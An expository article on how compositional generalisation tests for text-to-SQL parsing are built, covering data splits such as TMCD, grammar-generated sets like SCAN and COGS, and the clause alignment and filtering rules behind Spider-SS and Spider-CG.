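# Building compositional generalisation tests by substituting and appending clauses, and the risks of generated examples

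## What a compositional generalisation test measures

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. The usual example comes from SCAN, a set of short commands paired with the actions that carry them out, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A model can learn "jump twice", "walk" and "walk twice" without error and still produce the wrong actions for "jump twice and walk". In *Measuring and Improving Compositional Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Component Alignment* (2022), Gan, Chen and colleagues describe this failure as common to many models. A person who understood the shorter commands would need no practice on the longer one. Lake and Baroni suspected that the lack of this ability helps explain why neural networks need so much training data.

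Researchers train a model on one set of examples, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. Ordinarily they shuffle a single pool of examples and divide it, so that both sets hold the same kinds of item in about the same proportions. The two sets then share a distribution, and the test is in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test differs from the training data in some stated respect, and in a compositional test that respect is how the parts fit together. A model that has trained on pictures of yellow apples and green bananas, to take the example in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* by Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), should recognise a green apple. Their formal definition requires the training and test distributions over combinations to have disjoint supports:

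supp(P_train) ∩ supp(P_test) = ∅

The combinations in the test lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of combinations with a probability above zero, so none of them could have appeared in training.

The combinations in a compositional generalisation test can be close to the training ones or far from them, and this distance strongly affects accuracy. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image models while varying how many attributes, such as shape, size and colour, a test image could share with its nearest training image. No model handled attribute values that were absent from training. Nearly all scored perfectly when the full combination had appeared in training. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared attributes.

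A new combination can also have the same effect as one the model has already learned. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the result of chains of operations on strings of letters. One operation keeps only the vowels, another returns the most frequent letter, and another sorts. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, several orderings of the chain give the same result, and a model can get an unseen ordering right by treating it like one it has learned. When the researchers removed such equivalents from the test, accuracy fell to near zero for models trained only on final outputs. They argue that "unseen" should mean a new mapping from input to output, a stricter standard than most existing tests apply.

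### Questions, queries and Spider

Much of this research concerns semantic parsing, the task of mapping a sentence to a formal expression that a computer can execute. When the target is SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the task is text-to-SQL. Its best-known dataset for complex queries is Spider, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) present in *Spider*. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours on it and wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. One of the easy items pairs the question "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" with this query:

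```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM cars_data
WHERE cylinders > 4
```

SELECT introduces what the query should return. COUNT(*) is the number of rows, with the asterisk standing for whole rows rather than any one column. FROM names the table to search, cars_data. WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition, in this case a value above 4 in the cylinders column. A grader compares the model's output with this stored query, which is the question's gold answer.

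The question is made up of two question clauses, each expressing one part of the request. "What is the number of cars" corresponds to the first two lines of the query, and "with more than 4 cylinders" corresponds to the last. A model that has seen both clauses in other questions about the same database should be able to handle them together.

Spider's standard test does not isolate compositional generalisation. Yu and colleagues kept the test databases out of training, so a model may fail because a column name never appeared in its training data. TypeSQL, a system of the time, scored 33.0% when training and test questions could share a database, and 8.2% when the test databases were new.

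### Dividing existing data differently

The compositional test that takes the least work reuses a dataset that people have already written and changes only which examples are used for training and which for testing. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) showed in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that many questions in older text-to-SQL datasets share the same query except for names, so dividing the data by question puts the same query in both training and test. They built a deliberately limited system that can only pick a query template from the training set and fill in the names. It still scored 80% on a set of students' questions about university courses, higher than all five neural systems they ran on the same data.

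Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used a template split, which replaces the names in each query with placeholders, groups the questions whose queries then match, and puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. With this split, the limited system scored 0 on the course questions and the best neural system scored 2%. In one of their examples, the training set has a question about which courses Professor Smith teaches and another about which courses take place on a Friday. The model then has to answer a question about Professor Smith's Friday courses without having seen that query in any wording. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks table and column names, because earlier versions of the split allowed queries with identical structure in both sets if their columns differed.

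A length split puts the longest examples in the test. *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization* (2020) does this for GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions about US geography, by holding out the 280 examples with the longest queries. Such a split is easy to make, but its scores are hard to interpret because a model can fail either by combining the parts wrongly or by ending its output too early. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, found that T5, a pre-trained language model from Google, rarely produced anything much longer than the longest output in its training set. Lake and Baroni had earlier tried to separate the two causes on SCAN. They trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and 60.2% when they prevented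 it from ending its answer before the correct length. Stopping early therefore explains much of the failure, but not all of it.

Shaw and colleagues wanted firmer control over the parts. Keysers and colleagues had supplied the idea in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019): keep the distribution of single elements, or atoms, nearly the same in training and test, and make the distribution of their combinations, or compounds, as different as possible. In one query language for GeoQuery, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Shaw and colleagues adapted the method to human-written data by defining both on the query alone, and called the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split. They measure the divergence as

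D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 · q^0.9

where the sum runs over all compounds, p is a compound's weighted share of the training set and q its share of the test set. D is 0 when the shares agree and 1 when the two sets have no compound in common. The small exponent on p gives even a rare appearance in training a lot of weight. If a single compound made up the whole test set and 1% of the training set, D would be about 0.37, and taking that 1% away would send it to 1. The algorithm starts from a random division, swaps examples until every atom appears at least once in training, and then keeps making swaps that raise D without breaking that condition.

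Shaw and colleagues applied all these splits to part of Spider, this time letting training and test share databases. They scored the smaller of two T5 models on each split.

| Split of Spider | Test items with an atom absent from training | Compound divergence | T5-Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.2% | 0.03 | 82.0% |
| Template | 30.3% | 0.08 | 59.2% |
| Length | 27.4% | 0.08 | 49.0% |
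| TMCD | 0% | 0.18 | 60.9% |

In the template and length splits, more than a quarter of the test items contain an atom that never appeared in training, so the combinations are not the only thing that is new. In the template split, these unseen atoms explain only part of the drop in performance. T5 scored 61.6% on the items whose atoms had all appeared in training, still some 20 points below its score on the random split. The TMCD split ensures that the atoms in the test queries appear in training, but it does not guarantee this for the words in the questions. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, also object that a split of this kind may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference between the training and test sets.

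Re-splitting a dataset cannot add new examples. Gan and colleagues abandon the approach for this reason. They describe such splits as "limited by the dataset content", which makes it hard to build a demanding test while keeping every question clause in training. When an example moves to the test set, its clauses leave the training set unless another training question uses them, so the test item may contain an unfamiliar clause as well as an unfamiliar combination. People seldom phrase a condition in exactly the same way twice, so the more strictly a researcher requires test clauses to appear in training, the fewer examples qualify.

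### Generating examples from a grammar

SCAN consists of every command that a small grammar permits, 20,910 in all, built from 13 words and carried out with 6 actions. The grammar's rules also determine what each command means. For example, the actions for "x twice" are the actions for x, repeated. Lake and Baroni could therefore decide exactly what a network would see in training. After training on a random 80% of the commands, their best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In another experiment, the training set contained "jump" only as a bare command, alongside every combination of "walk", "run" and "look", and the test consisted of "jump" in combinations. The best network scored 1.2%. With "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%. Because the data were controlled, this difference can be traced to the training set, where the action of turning left occurs throughout, in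 commands such as "walk left", but the action of jumping occurs only with the bare word.

Shaw and colleagues list several specialised models that had, years ago, already scored 100% on more than one SCAN split. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% for a model that never trained on SCAN, while ordinary transformers trained directly on it still failed on longer commands and new templates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy on the length split generally declines as the required output grows, whichever training method the researchers used.

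COGS applies the same approach to a language closer to English. Kim and Linzen generated sentences from a grammar and paired each with a logical form that represents its meaning. For example, the word "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). A collection of natural text would not limit the word to one role. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 for each of 21 such cases. Networks from 2020 scored 96–99% on an in-distribution test and 16–35% on the generalisation set. They scored at or near zero on cases where the sentence structure itself was new.

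This control limits the language to what the rules can produce. COGS includes only verbs to which a pattern applies, so a model loses no marks for extending the pattern of "Jane shipped John the cake" to "donate", even though English does not allow "Emma donated the museum the book". SCAN is narrower still, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply that Baroni himself co-wrote, argued that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The format of the answers can also distort scores, as *ReCOGS* (2023) found for COGS.

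Success on such data also transfers poorly. Shaw and colleagues built a parser that induces its own grammar from the training examples. It scored 100% on every SCAN split they tried, but between 0.0% and 1.3% on their splits of Spider, where the words of a question do not correspond closely to the parts of an SQL query. Sun, Williams and Hupkes later found, in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), that synthetic and human-written tests often rank models differently.

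### Recombining pieces of existing examples

Recombination combines features of both methods. The researcher splits human-written examples into clauses, each paired with the matching part of the gold answer, and builds new examples by substituting or appending clauses. The wording within each clause is still human-written. Gan and colleagues produced the 45,599 questions of Spider-CG this way from about 8,000 Spider examples. If the clauses come from training questions, the model has already seen every clause in the new question, a condition that is hard to meet with a re-split.

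The choice of parts also changes what counts as a new combination. A TMCD split takes its parts from the SQL query, so a model may have to recognise that "the oldest student" and "students who is the oldest" (grammar as in the original) need the same SQL. Gan and colleagues define the parts by the syntax of the question and do not expect a model to do this, but they do expect one that has learned "List the id of the oldest dog" to handle a request for the name of the oldest student. Low scores on the two tests can therefore have different causes, even when both start from Spider.

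Recombination can join pieces that don't belong together. For example, "with more than 4 cylinders" makes sense in a question about cars but not in one about countries, so the procedure needs rules for which pieces can be joined. Those rules, like the rules of a grammar, can leave a generation artefact, which is a regularity in the test data that comes from how the data was made and is unrelated to the ability being tested.

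WikiSQL contains 80,654 questions about tables from Wikipedia. A program generated the questions and crowd workers rephrased them. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that more than half of the SQL queries follow one pattern, which returns one column from the rows where some column equals a given value. A model that always produced this pattern, without reading the question, would get the query's structure right more than half the time.

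## Cutting questions into clauses with their own answers

Moving a clause from one question to another changes the gold answer too. If "with more than 4 cylinders" is removed from a question about cars, `WHERE cylinders > 4` has to be removed from the query. Spider pairs whole questions with whole queries and does not record which parts correspond. Anyone who wants to recombine its examples must first match the parts, a step researchers call alignment.

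Matching words is not enough to pair each clause with its SQL. Gan and colleagues point to a question in which "youngest" refers to a column called age. The same phrase can also need different SQL in different questions. In *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) aligned questions about Wikipedia tables with SQL by hand, and they matched "how long" sometimes to subtracting one column from another and sometimes to counting rows. Hand-written rules can work for a small dataset on one subject, but in 2022 Gan and colleagues knew of no simple method that would work across Spider's many databases.

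They therefore built the aligned pieces themselves and called the result Spider-SS, for "sub-sentence", their name for a question clause. It covers Spider's 7,000 training questions and 1,034 development questions, but has no test set because Spider's test questions were not public. A program cut each question into clauses, and people then matched each clause with its piece of the query.

### Where the program cuts

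The program starts with a dependency parse from spaCy, a free language-processing library. In the parse, every word except one depends on another word, and a label names the relation between them. In "cars with more than 4 cylinders", the word "with" depends on "cars" and has the label prep, for preposition. Cutting that link separates "with more than 4 cylinders" from "cars". The program looks for nine labels.

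| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| prep | a preposition and what follows it | cars *with more than 4 cylinders* |
| relcl | a relative clause | students *who have a pet* |
| acl | another kind of clause attached to a noun | museums *opened after 2010* |
| advcl | a clause attached to a verb | show the price *if the shop is open* |
| npadvmod | a noun phrase that works as an adverb | shops that opened *last year* |
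| nsubj, nsubjpass, csubj | the subject of a verb, of a passive verb, or a whole clause as subject | *which film* has the most actors |
| conj | the second of two joined items | houses *or apartments* |

Gan and colleagues chose these labels because they separate the main clause of a question from its subordinate clauses and modifiers. The SQL query has a similar division. The main clause names what the user wants and corresponds to SELECT, while the other parts restrict the results, which corresponds to WHERE, or sort them, which corresponds to ORDER BY.

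Cutting at all these links would split some questions in the wrong place, so the program reverses some of the cuts. It rejoins the two pieces when a cut falls inside the name of a table or column, such as "date of birth", which contains a preposition. It also undoes any cut that leaves a single word on its own. Questions with no sensible place to cut keep the whole query as their label.

Gan and colleagues refined the program on the training questions, then checked 500 examples from the development set by hand and found fewer than 3% of the splits unsatisfactory. The development questions concern databases that do not occur in training, so this is a fair test of how the program handles new material. The researchers later ran the program on generated test questions too. The check covers only where the program cut the questions. Whether each clause then received the right piece of the query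 depends on the annotators.

### Why the labels are in NatSQL

SQL often cannot be cut along the same lines as the question. One Spider question asks for locations that have both a race track with more than 90,000 seats and a race track with fewer than 70,000. No single track meets both conditions, so a query that put them together in one WHERE line would return nothing. The SQL has to make two lists of locations and keep those that appear in both:

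```
SELECT Location FROM track WHERE Seating > 90000
INTERSECT
SELECT Location FROM track WHERE Seating < 70000
```

The words "What are the locations" now correspond to two SELECTs, and nothing in the question corresponds to INTERSECT, so an annotator could not divide this query among the question's clauses.

Spider-SS therefore uses NatSQL, a simplified query language that Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed in *Natural SQL* to follow the wording of questions more closely. It keeps SELECT, WHERE and ORDER BY but drops the parts of SQL that people rarely mention in questions: FROM, the JOIN that connects tables, GROUP BY, nested queries, and operators such as INTERSECT that combine the results of two queries. An earlier simplified language, SemQL, had already removed FROM, JOIN and GROUP BY but still needed INTERSECT. Each clause of the race-track question corresponds to one line of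 NatSQL.

| Question clause | NatSQL |
|---|---|
| What are the locations | `SELECT Track.Location` |
| that have both tracks with more than 90000 seats, | `WHERE Track.Seating > 90000` |
| and tracks with fewer than 70000 seats? | `AND Track.Seating < 70000` |

The last two lines would contradict each other in ordinary SQL, but NatSQL is an intermediate language that a program converts to SQL before anyone runs it. When the program cannot fit two conditions into one query, it writes two queries and combines them with an operator such as INTERSECT, so the annotator does not have to think about it. *NLI4DB* (2025), a survey of systems that let people query databases in ordinary language, lists being unambiguous as one requirement for an intermediate language, because a program has to translate it. NatSQL relies on its conversion rules to resolve ambiguity, and they fail on a small share of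 queries.

Some question clauses have no condition in SQL. For "Find the name of students who have a pet", the SQL joins the student table to the has_pet table, which leaves out students without a pet. NatSQL turns this join into a condition, `WHERE @ join has_pet.*`, which corresponds to "who have a pet". The @ sign stands for a column that the question does not mention. To find it, the converter looks first for a foreign key, which is a column in one table that refers to rows in another, then for columns with the same name, and finally uses the columns that identify each table's rows.

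NatSQL also makes it easier to append a clause. A request for properties that are houses or apartments needs one SQL query with OR in its WHERE line. When "with more than 1 room" is added to the request, Spider's gold answer becomes two queries joined by UNION, while the NatSQL version only gains `AND prop.room > 1`. A program that appends clauses can therefore add the new label to the old ones in NatSQL, whereas in SQL it would have to restructure the query.

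Spider-SS uses a variant of NatSQL that retains GROUP BY because a few question clauses require grouping. Some of its answers differ from Spider's because the annotators preferred the correct query closest to the wording of the clause and corrected Spider's errors. After conversion to SQL, 90.7% of the Spider-SS training queries have the same structure as Spider's. The figure for an ordinary version of NatSQL with GROUP BY is 96.6%. In the notes to their code, Gan and colleagues explain that the Spider-SS version scores lower because it corrects annotation errors and handles more operators.

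### Clauses that say too little

Sometimes a clause does not contain everything in its label. Gan and colleagues mark three such cases.

The keyword "extra" marks a clause that names a column but no operation. One question asks for customers sorted by email address and phone number, and the program puts the phone number in a clause of its own. That clause doesn't mention sorting, so the annotators wrote "extra" and the column instead of an ORDER BY. The program that assembles the full query then uses the clauses on either side to place the column.

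"NO MENTIONED" marks an instruction whose column is not mentioned in the corresponding clause. In a question about farms, the clause "in ascending order" corresponds to a sort by the total number of horses, but the horses are mentioned only elsewhere in the question. "NONE" marks a clause that contributes nothing to the query.

Gan and colleagues exclude every clause marked "extra" or "NO MENTIONED" from the pieces they recombine, to prevent errors. For example, if "in ascending order" moved to another question with its original label, the gold answer would sort by a column that readers could not infer from the new question.

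### Who matched the clauses, and how reliably

Two graduate students in computer science matched the clauses of each question to pieces of its NatSQL query. They trained on written guidelines and samples, and each could start only after the whole team had approved a trial batch. A tool showed them the clauses and pieces side by side, and they picked the piece that belonged to each clause, or wrote a new one in the rare cases where none fitted. Both students labelled every example. When their labels differed, they discussed them, and if they could not agree that one was right, the researchers labelled the example.

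Accuracy matters more here than in an ordinary dataset because a wrong label on a clause can spoil every generated question that uses the clause, while a wrong label in Spider spoils only one question. Gan and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed before discussion. Shi and colleagues do for their dataset, SQUALL, in which two annotators linked single words and short phrases to fragments of SQL. The annotators' links agreed in 75.1% of cases in a pilot, and in 93.3% after discussion. Aligning took an average of 15.0 seconds per question, on top of the 33.9 seconds it took to write the SQL.

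Language models now do much of this work. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (Tian, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that breaks a query into steps and has a model find the words in the question that express each step. The tool highlights unmatched words and steps in red for a person to fix. In one example, the question asks about the marketing department but the query filters by department number 5, so the tool highlights both the phrase and the step. Twelve people tried the tool, and their data contained 87% fewer errors than data they wrote by hand. *SQLens* (2025) similarly prompts a model to link phrases to SQL clauses and state whether it is confident in each link.

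A model can also invent a link between the question and the SQL. Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Context Bank*, guard against this by using ordinary software to divide the SQL into fragments and accepting a model's link only if the words it cites occur exactly in the question. One example asks how many schools in Amador have a low grade of 9 and a high grade of 12. Four of the five decisions in its SQL correspond to words in the question. The fifth, a join between two tables, follows from how the database is organised. Li and colleagues label the join "structural" and leave it in the SQL, whereas NatSQL would remove it.

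### Words, phrases, clauses or whole sentences

Smaller pieces allow more new combinations. If any condition could follow any main clause, 100 questions with one main clause and one condition each would yield 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairings, of which 9,900 are new. Cutting each condition into two interchangeable parts would raise the total to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. Whole sentences can only be placed one after another, so they give no new combinations of this kind.

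Small pieces also produce more nonsense, because each swapped word can introduce an error, while a swapped clause can create awkward wording only at the join. Small pieces are also harder to align. In SQUALL, only 49.8% of the words in the questions have a counterpart in the SQL. The rest are mostly words such as "what" and "is". Aligning single words doesn't show whether these should move, but they move automatically when a whole clause is swapped.

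The number of combinations also depends on which pieces may replace each other. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (2019) introduces GECA, a method for making extra training data that treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur at least once in exactly the same context. In *SUBS* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2022), the pieces are branches of a tree that links each part of the question to part of the answer, and two branches are interchangeable if their outermost functions match. "Largest state" can therefore be replaced by "largest city in the smallest state in the USA". The two methods produced very different amounts of data from the same 519 GeoQuery questions.

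| Method | New examples | Average length of a swapped piece | Longest swapped piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECA | 804 | 1.93 tokens | 4 tokens |
| SUBS | 29,039 | 5.99 tokens | 25 tokens |

Nearly all of GECA's swaps exchanged names such as "Illinois" and "Arizona" or simple nouns such as "area". SUBS could swap branches of any size, and it produced 36 times as many examples as GECA. Using larger pieces therefore need not reduce the number of examples in practice, even though they limit what is possible in principle.

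The longer pieces depend on good alignment. Yang and colleagues trained and tested a parser on a template split of GeoQuery. It scored 58% without extra data and 60% with data from GECA. With data from SUBS, it scored 79% when the trees were annotated partly by hand and 72% when a program induced them.

These methods make training data, where an odd sentence may do little harm. In a test, a model can lose marks on a question that makes no sense. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Math Word Problem Solving* (2022), which adapts GECA to arithmetic problems, notes that its simple patterns easily produce illogical substitutions, and adds a second program to judge the results. Using whole clauses reduces this problem but leaves some combinations untested. A model that has memorised "with more than 4 cylinders" as a unit can handle it in a new question without being able to combine "fewer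 than" with "4 cylinders". A high score on a test built from clauses is evidence that the model can join familiar clauses, but only weak evidence that it can handle new combinations inside them.

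## Substituting and appending clauses

Once each clause has its own label, a program can substitute and append clauses in a few lines of code. Gan and colleagues did this with Spider-SS to produce Spider-CG. Most of the method consists of rules for rejecting combinations.

### Which clauses can move

The program substitutes and appends compositional elements. An element consists of one or more neighbouring question clauses and their NatSQL, which may contain only WHERE and ORDER BY. To find one, the program reads a question's clauses from either end, collecting them until it reaches a clause of another type. In the race-track question, for example, it starts from the end, collects the conditions about 70,000 and 90,000 seats, and stops at "What are the locations", which corresponds to SELECT. The two conditions become a single element, so the program substitutes or appends them together.

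Some questions supply no element, such as one that asks about the youngest pet and then how much it weighs. Its final clause adds the weight to SELECT, so the program stops immediately whichever end it starts from, and never reaches the sort by age in the middle.

SELECT is never substituted or appended because it corresponds to the question's main clause. A restriction such as "who have a pet" can attach to a different main clause, but a question cannot take a second main clause as a restriction.

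Even with SELECT kept in place, the program can still recombine main clauses and conditions. Suppose two questions have the main clauses M1 and M2 and the conditions C1 and C2. Swapping the conditions gives M1 + C2 and M2 + C1, the same two questions that swapping the main clauses would give. But the rule prevents any change inside a main clause. If one question asks for the students' names and another for their ages, the program cannot produce a question that asks for both.

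### Going through the pairs

The program compares each element with every other element from the same database. In outline, it works like this:

```
for each database:
    for each element A:
        for each other element B:
            if B can replace A:
                add to CG-SUB: A's question with B instead of A
            if B can follow A:
                add to CG-APP: A's question with B after A
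```

Substitution produces the CG-SUB part of Spider-CG, and appending produces CG-APP. Substitution and appending have separate tests, so a pair A and B can pass both, one or neither. When B replaces A, the program removes A's clauses and their NatSQL and inserts B's. When B follows A, the program keeps A and joins B to it with "and" or "or". It uses "or" only for WHERE conditions, since a sort order cannot be an alternative to a condition.

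The order of a pair matters. Replacing A with B gives A's main clause with B's condition, while replacing B with A gives B's main clause with A's condition. In a database with n elements, A can be any of the n and B any of the remaining n − 1, so the number of candidate pairs is

n(n − 1)

The filters reject most pairs of elements. *Adapt and Decompose* (2023), which uses Spider-SS to write prompts for language models, gives the number of databases behind Spider's questions: 140 for the 7,000 training questions and 20 for the development questions. The training databases therefore average 50 questions and about 148 substitutions each. If every question supplied one element, an average database would have 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible pairs, and about 6% of them would have passed the substitution test.

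The number of candidate pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of elements. A database with 20 elements has 380 pairs, while one with 100 has 9,900. Databases with many questions can therefore make up a disproportionate share of the test. Clauses that fit easily into other questions also recur often, so 20,000 generated questions provide less independent evidence about a model than 20,000 questions that people wrote separately.

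### Why elements stay in their own database

An element's query refers to particular tables and columns, so Gan and colleagues run the program separately for each database. For example, the condition `cylinders > 4` can't be used in a database about singers that has no `cylinders` column.

*SQL-Exchange* (Daviran, Lin and Rafiei, 2025) uses language models to move a query from one database to another while keeping its structure, which requires changing much of the rest. In one example, a request for the "bad aliases" in the city of Aguadilla, from a database of postal codes, becomes a request for the bond types in a molecule. The query still joins two tables and filters on one value, but every table, column and value is different, and so is nearly all of the question.

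Models are bad at moving a query to a different database without guidance. When the researchers asked Gemini to move a query about the average price of dating apps to a database about payment cards, it kept the filter for "Dating" and averaged a price column that did not exist. When they first replaced all names and values in the query with placeholders, the share of queries that kept their structure rose from 13.1% to 66.6% for one Gemini model on BIRD, another large text-to-SQL benchmark.

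Daviran and colleagues wanted examples for prompts and training, where new wording is welcome. A compositional test needs clauses the model has already seen, so rewriting them for another database would defeat its purpose.

### Limits on complexity

The filters first restrict how complex a generated example can be. Gan and colleagues wanted no query to exceed the most complex ones in Spider. Otherwise a model could fail because a query was longer or more deeply nested than anything in its training data. The program counts these features of the generated example:

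| Feature | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Subqueries | 1 |
| HAVING conditions | 1 |
| WHERE conditions | 3 |
| ORDER BY clauses | 1 |
| New conditions added to a subquery | 0 |
| Question clauses, when appending | 3 |

A subquery is a query inside another query. For example, finding singers above the average age requires a subquery that calculates the average. HAVING filters groups of rows instead of single rows. To find writers with more than one book, a query groups the books by writer and uses HAVING to keep the groups with more than one row.

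The ban on new conditions in a subquery also avoids an ambiguity. One Spider query counts the visitors who did not visit any museum opened after 2010. In SQL, the condition on the year is inside a subquery about museums, but in NatSQL it appears without brackets as one more condition at the end. A condition added after it could apply to the museums or to the visitors.

Some of these limits are stricter than Spider itself. *Natural SQL* discusses a Spider question about films with more than 5 actors and fewer than 3 copies in the inventory. Its SQL needs two HAVING conditions, one for the actors and one for the copies. Taken literally, the limit of one HAVING condition would stop the program from generating another question of this form, even though the training data contains one.

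The limit on question clauses applies only to appending, because a substitution does not clearly make a question more complex. The question that receives the new element already has at least two clauses, the main clause and element A. If the finished question can have no more than three, the program can add only one clause, and only to a question that had two. An element with two clauses, like the one from the race-track question, could be substituted for another element but not appended to one. CG-APP therefore tests only questions that are one clause longer than their sources. Gan and colleagues note that more clauses could be appended to the CG-SUB examples if someone needed more data.

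### Contradictions and repeated conditions

A combination can stay within these limits and still make no sense. The program therefore rejects three kinds of logical error.

It rejects any example that contains the same WHERE condition twice. Such repeats are likely in Spider because Yu and colleagues asked their annotators to add a second wording to some questions. Two wordings of a question about singers over 30, for example, would supply two elements with different words but the same condition, and appending one to the other would repeat that condition. Li and colleagues, the Google group that ties fragments of SQL to words in the question, examined Spider's 42 largest training databases. Among pairs of questions that shared at least a tenth of their logic, 11.1% were rewordings with the same SQL.

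The program also rejects a condition that denies the thing the question asks about. Gan and colleagues give the example "what is name of student that do not have any student".

The last rule concerns GROUP BY, which divides rows into groups before a query counts or averages them. People seldom mention grouping. For example, "who have written more than one book" implies one group per writer, but in a query that groups books by publisher, the same condition would count each publisher's books. If the queries contain GROUP BY clauses, the program requires them to be the same.

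None of these rules, as Gan and colleagues describe them, compares the values in two conditions. A question about cars "with more than 4 cylinders and with fewer than 3 cylinders" repeats nothing and does not deny that the cars exist, yet no car fits it. Banning every question of this form would also exclude the race-track question, which makes sense.

### Matching the noun

The remaining filter checks that the two clauses describe the same thing. A substituted element must modify the same noun as the element it replaces, and an appended element must modify the same noun as the last element in the question.

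The program uses the table in the element's query to identify the noun that the clause describes. If the question has already mentioned that table, the program assumes the clause describes it, because returning to a known object can only add detail about it. Otherwise, the program assumes the clause describes the word just before it, because a subordinate clause usually comes straight after its noun.

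Gan and colleagues illustrate the check with pairs of Spider questions. In one pair, the first question begins "Show name for all singers" and ends with the sort "ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest". The second is "How many concerts are there in year 2014 or 2015?" The sort describes singers and the year describes concerts, so the program rejects both results. Appending would give a list of singers sorted by age "and in year 2014 or 2015", and substitution would give "Show name for all singers in year 2014 or 2015". Running the combined query might not reveal the problem, because both questions concern the same database, and if a table there links singers to concerts, the query would return the singers who performed in those years. The question doesn't mention performing, so a reader would have to guess the relation that its gold answer depends on.

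The question about singers does combine with one that asks for the nation of the singer "who have a song having 'Hey' in its name" (grammar as in the original). Both clauses describe singers, so either can replace the other, and "ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest" can follow the condition about the song. The resulting question is clumsy, since it asks for one singer's nation and then sorts by age, but it passes because the filter checks whether the clauses fit together, not whether anyone would ask the question.

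In another pair, both clauses concern books and writers but describe different nouns. In "What are the titles of the books whose writer is not 'Elaine Lee'?", the word "books" comes before the condition, so the program treats the condition as describing books. In "List the writers who have written more than one book", the condition counts books, but the word "book" doesn't appear before it, so the program uses the preceding word, "writers". The program rejects the pair because the nouns differ. Without this check, the substitution would produce "What are the titles of the books who have written more than one book".

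Taking the preceding word as the one a clause describes is a rule of thumb, and it can fail. In "students in Boston who have a pet", the word before "who" is "Boston". If the program had no other information, it would look for clauses that describe Boston and reject good ones about students.

### Six questions from two

The longest worked example shows how many questions one pair of sources can produce. The pair is "List the writers who have written more than one book" and "Show writers who have published a book with price more than 40". Both conditions describe writers, so every combination passes the coherence check.

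| Main clause | Conditions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| List the writers | more than one book **and** a book above 40 | appending |
| List the writers | more than one book **or** a book above 40 | appending |
| Show writers | a book above 40 **and** more than one book | appending |
| Show writers | a book above 40 **or** more than one book | appending |
| List the writers | a book above 40 | substitution |
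| Show writers | more than one book | substitution |

The fifth question in Gan and colleagues' published list repeats the first source question, probably by mistake. The table instead shows that question with its condition replaced.

Each ordered pair can yield up to three questions, one by substitution and two by appending (one with "and", one with "or"), so n elements yield at most 3n(n − 1). But the six questions above contain only two new requests, one for writers who meet both conditions and one for writers who meet either, because the order of the conditions does not change which writers qualify. The substitutions only exchange "List the writers" for "Show writers", so each has the same meaning and query as one of the sources.

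A substituted question can thus combine clauses in a new sequence but still correspond to a familiar query. A model that has learned both sources only needs to recognise that "List" and "Show" mean the same here. Substitutions are harder when the two main clauses ask for different columns, because the query may then pair a SELECT with a condition it never accompanied in training.

The questions with "and" carry another risk when the program converts NatSQL to SQL. *Natural SQL* contains a similar request, for films that rent for 0.99 and have fewer than 3 copies in the inventory. Its SQL puts the fee in WHERE and the number of copies in HAVING. SQL applies WHERE first, so HAVING counts only the remaining rows. This doesn't affect the result for films, because every copy of a film has the same fee. If the query about writers took this form, it would discard all books that cost 40 or less before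 counting. A writer with one book at 50 and another at 10 fits the question, but the query would count only one book and leave the writer out. With "or", the program writes separate queries and merges their results with UNION, so each condition applies to all the books.

### The four subsets

Gan and colleagues ran the program on Spider-SS's training examples and separately on its development examples. Spider-CG therefore has four subsets, one for each combination of method and source. *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Rai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the kind of generalisation each one tests. T marks the subsets built from training examples, and D marks those built from development examples.

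| Subset | Method | Questions | Database in training? | Generalisation tested, according to Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-SUB-T | substitution | 20,686 | yes | none (in-distribution) |
| CG-SUB-D | substitution | 2,883 | no | new databases |
| CG-APP-T | appending | 18,793 | yes | new combinations |
| CG-APP-D | appending | 3,237 | no | new databases and new combinations |

CG-SUB has 23,569 questions and CG-APP has 22,030. Gan and colleagues call the T subsets "training sets" because of where their clauses come from, but use them only for testing in the experiments. They train their models on Spider's original training questions or on the Spider-SS version of them.

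Only the T subsets consist entirely of clauses a model has already seen. In the D subsets, the tables, columns and clauses are all new to the model, so an error on CG-APP-D could come from any of these or from their combination. Comparing CG-APP-D with Spider's own development questions is more informative, because both involve unfamiliar databases but only CG-APP-D has appended clauses.

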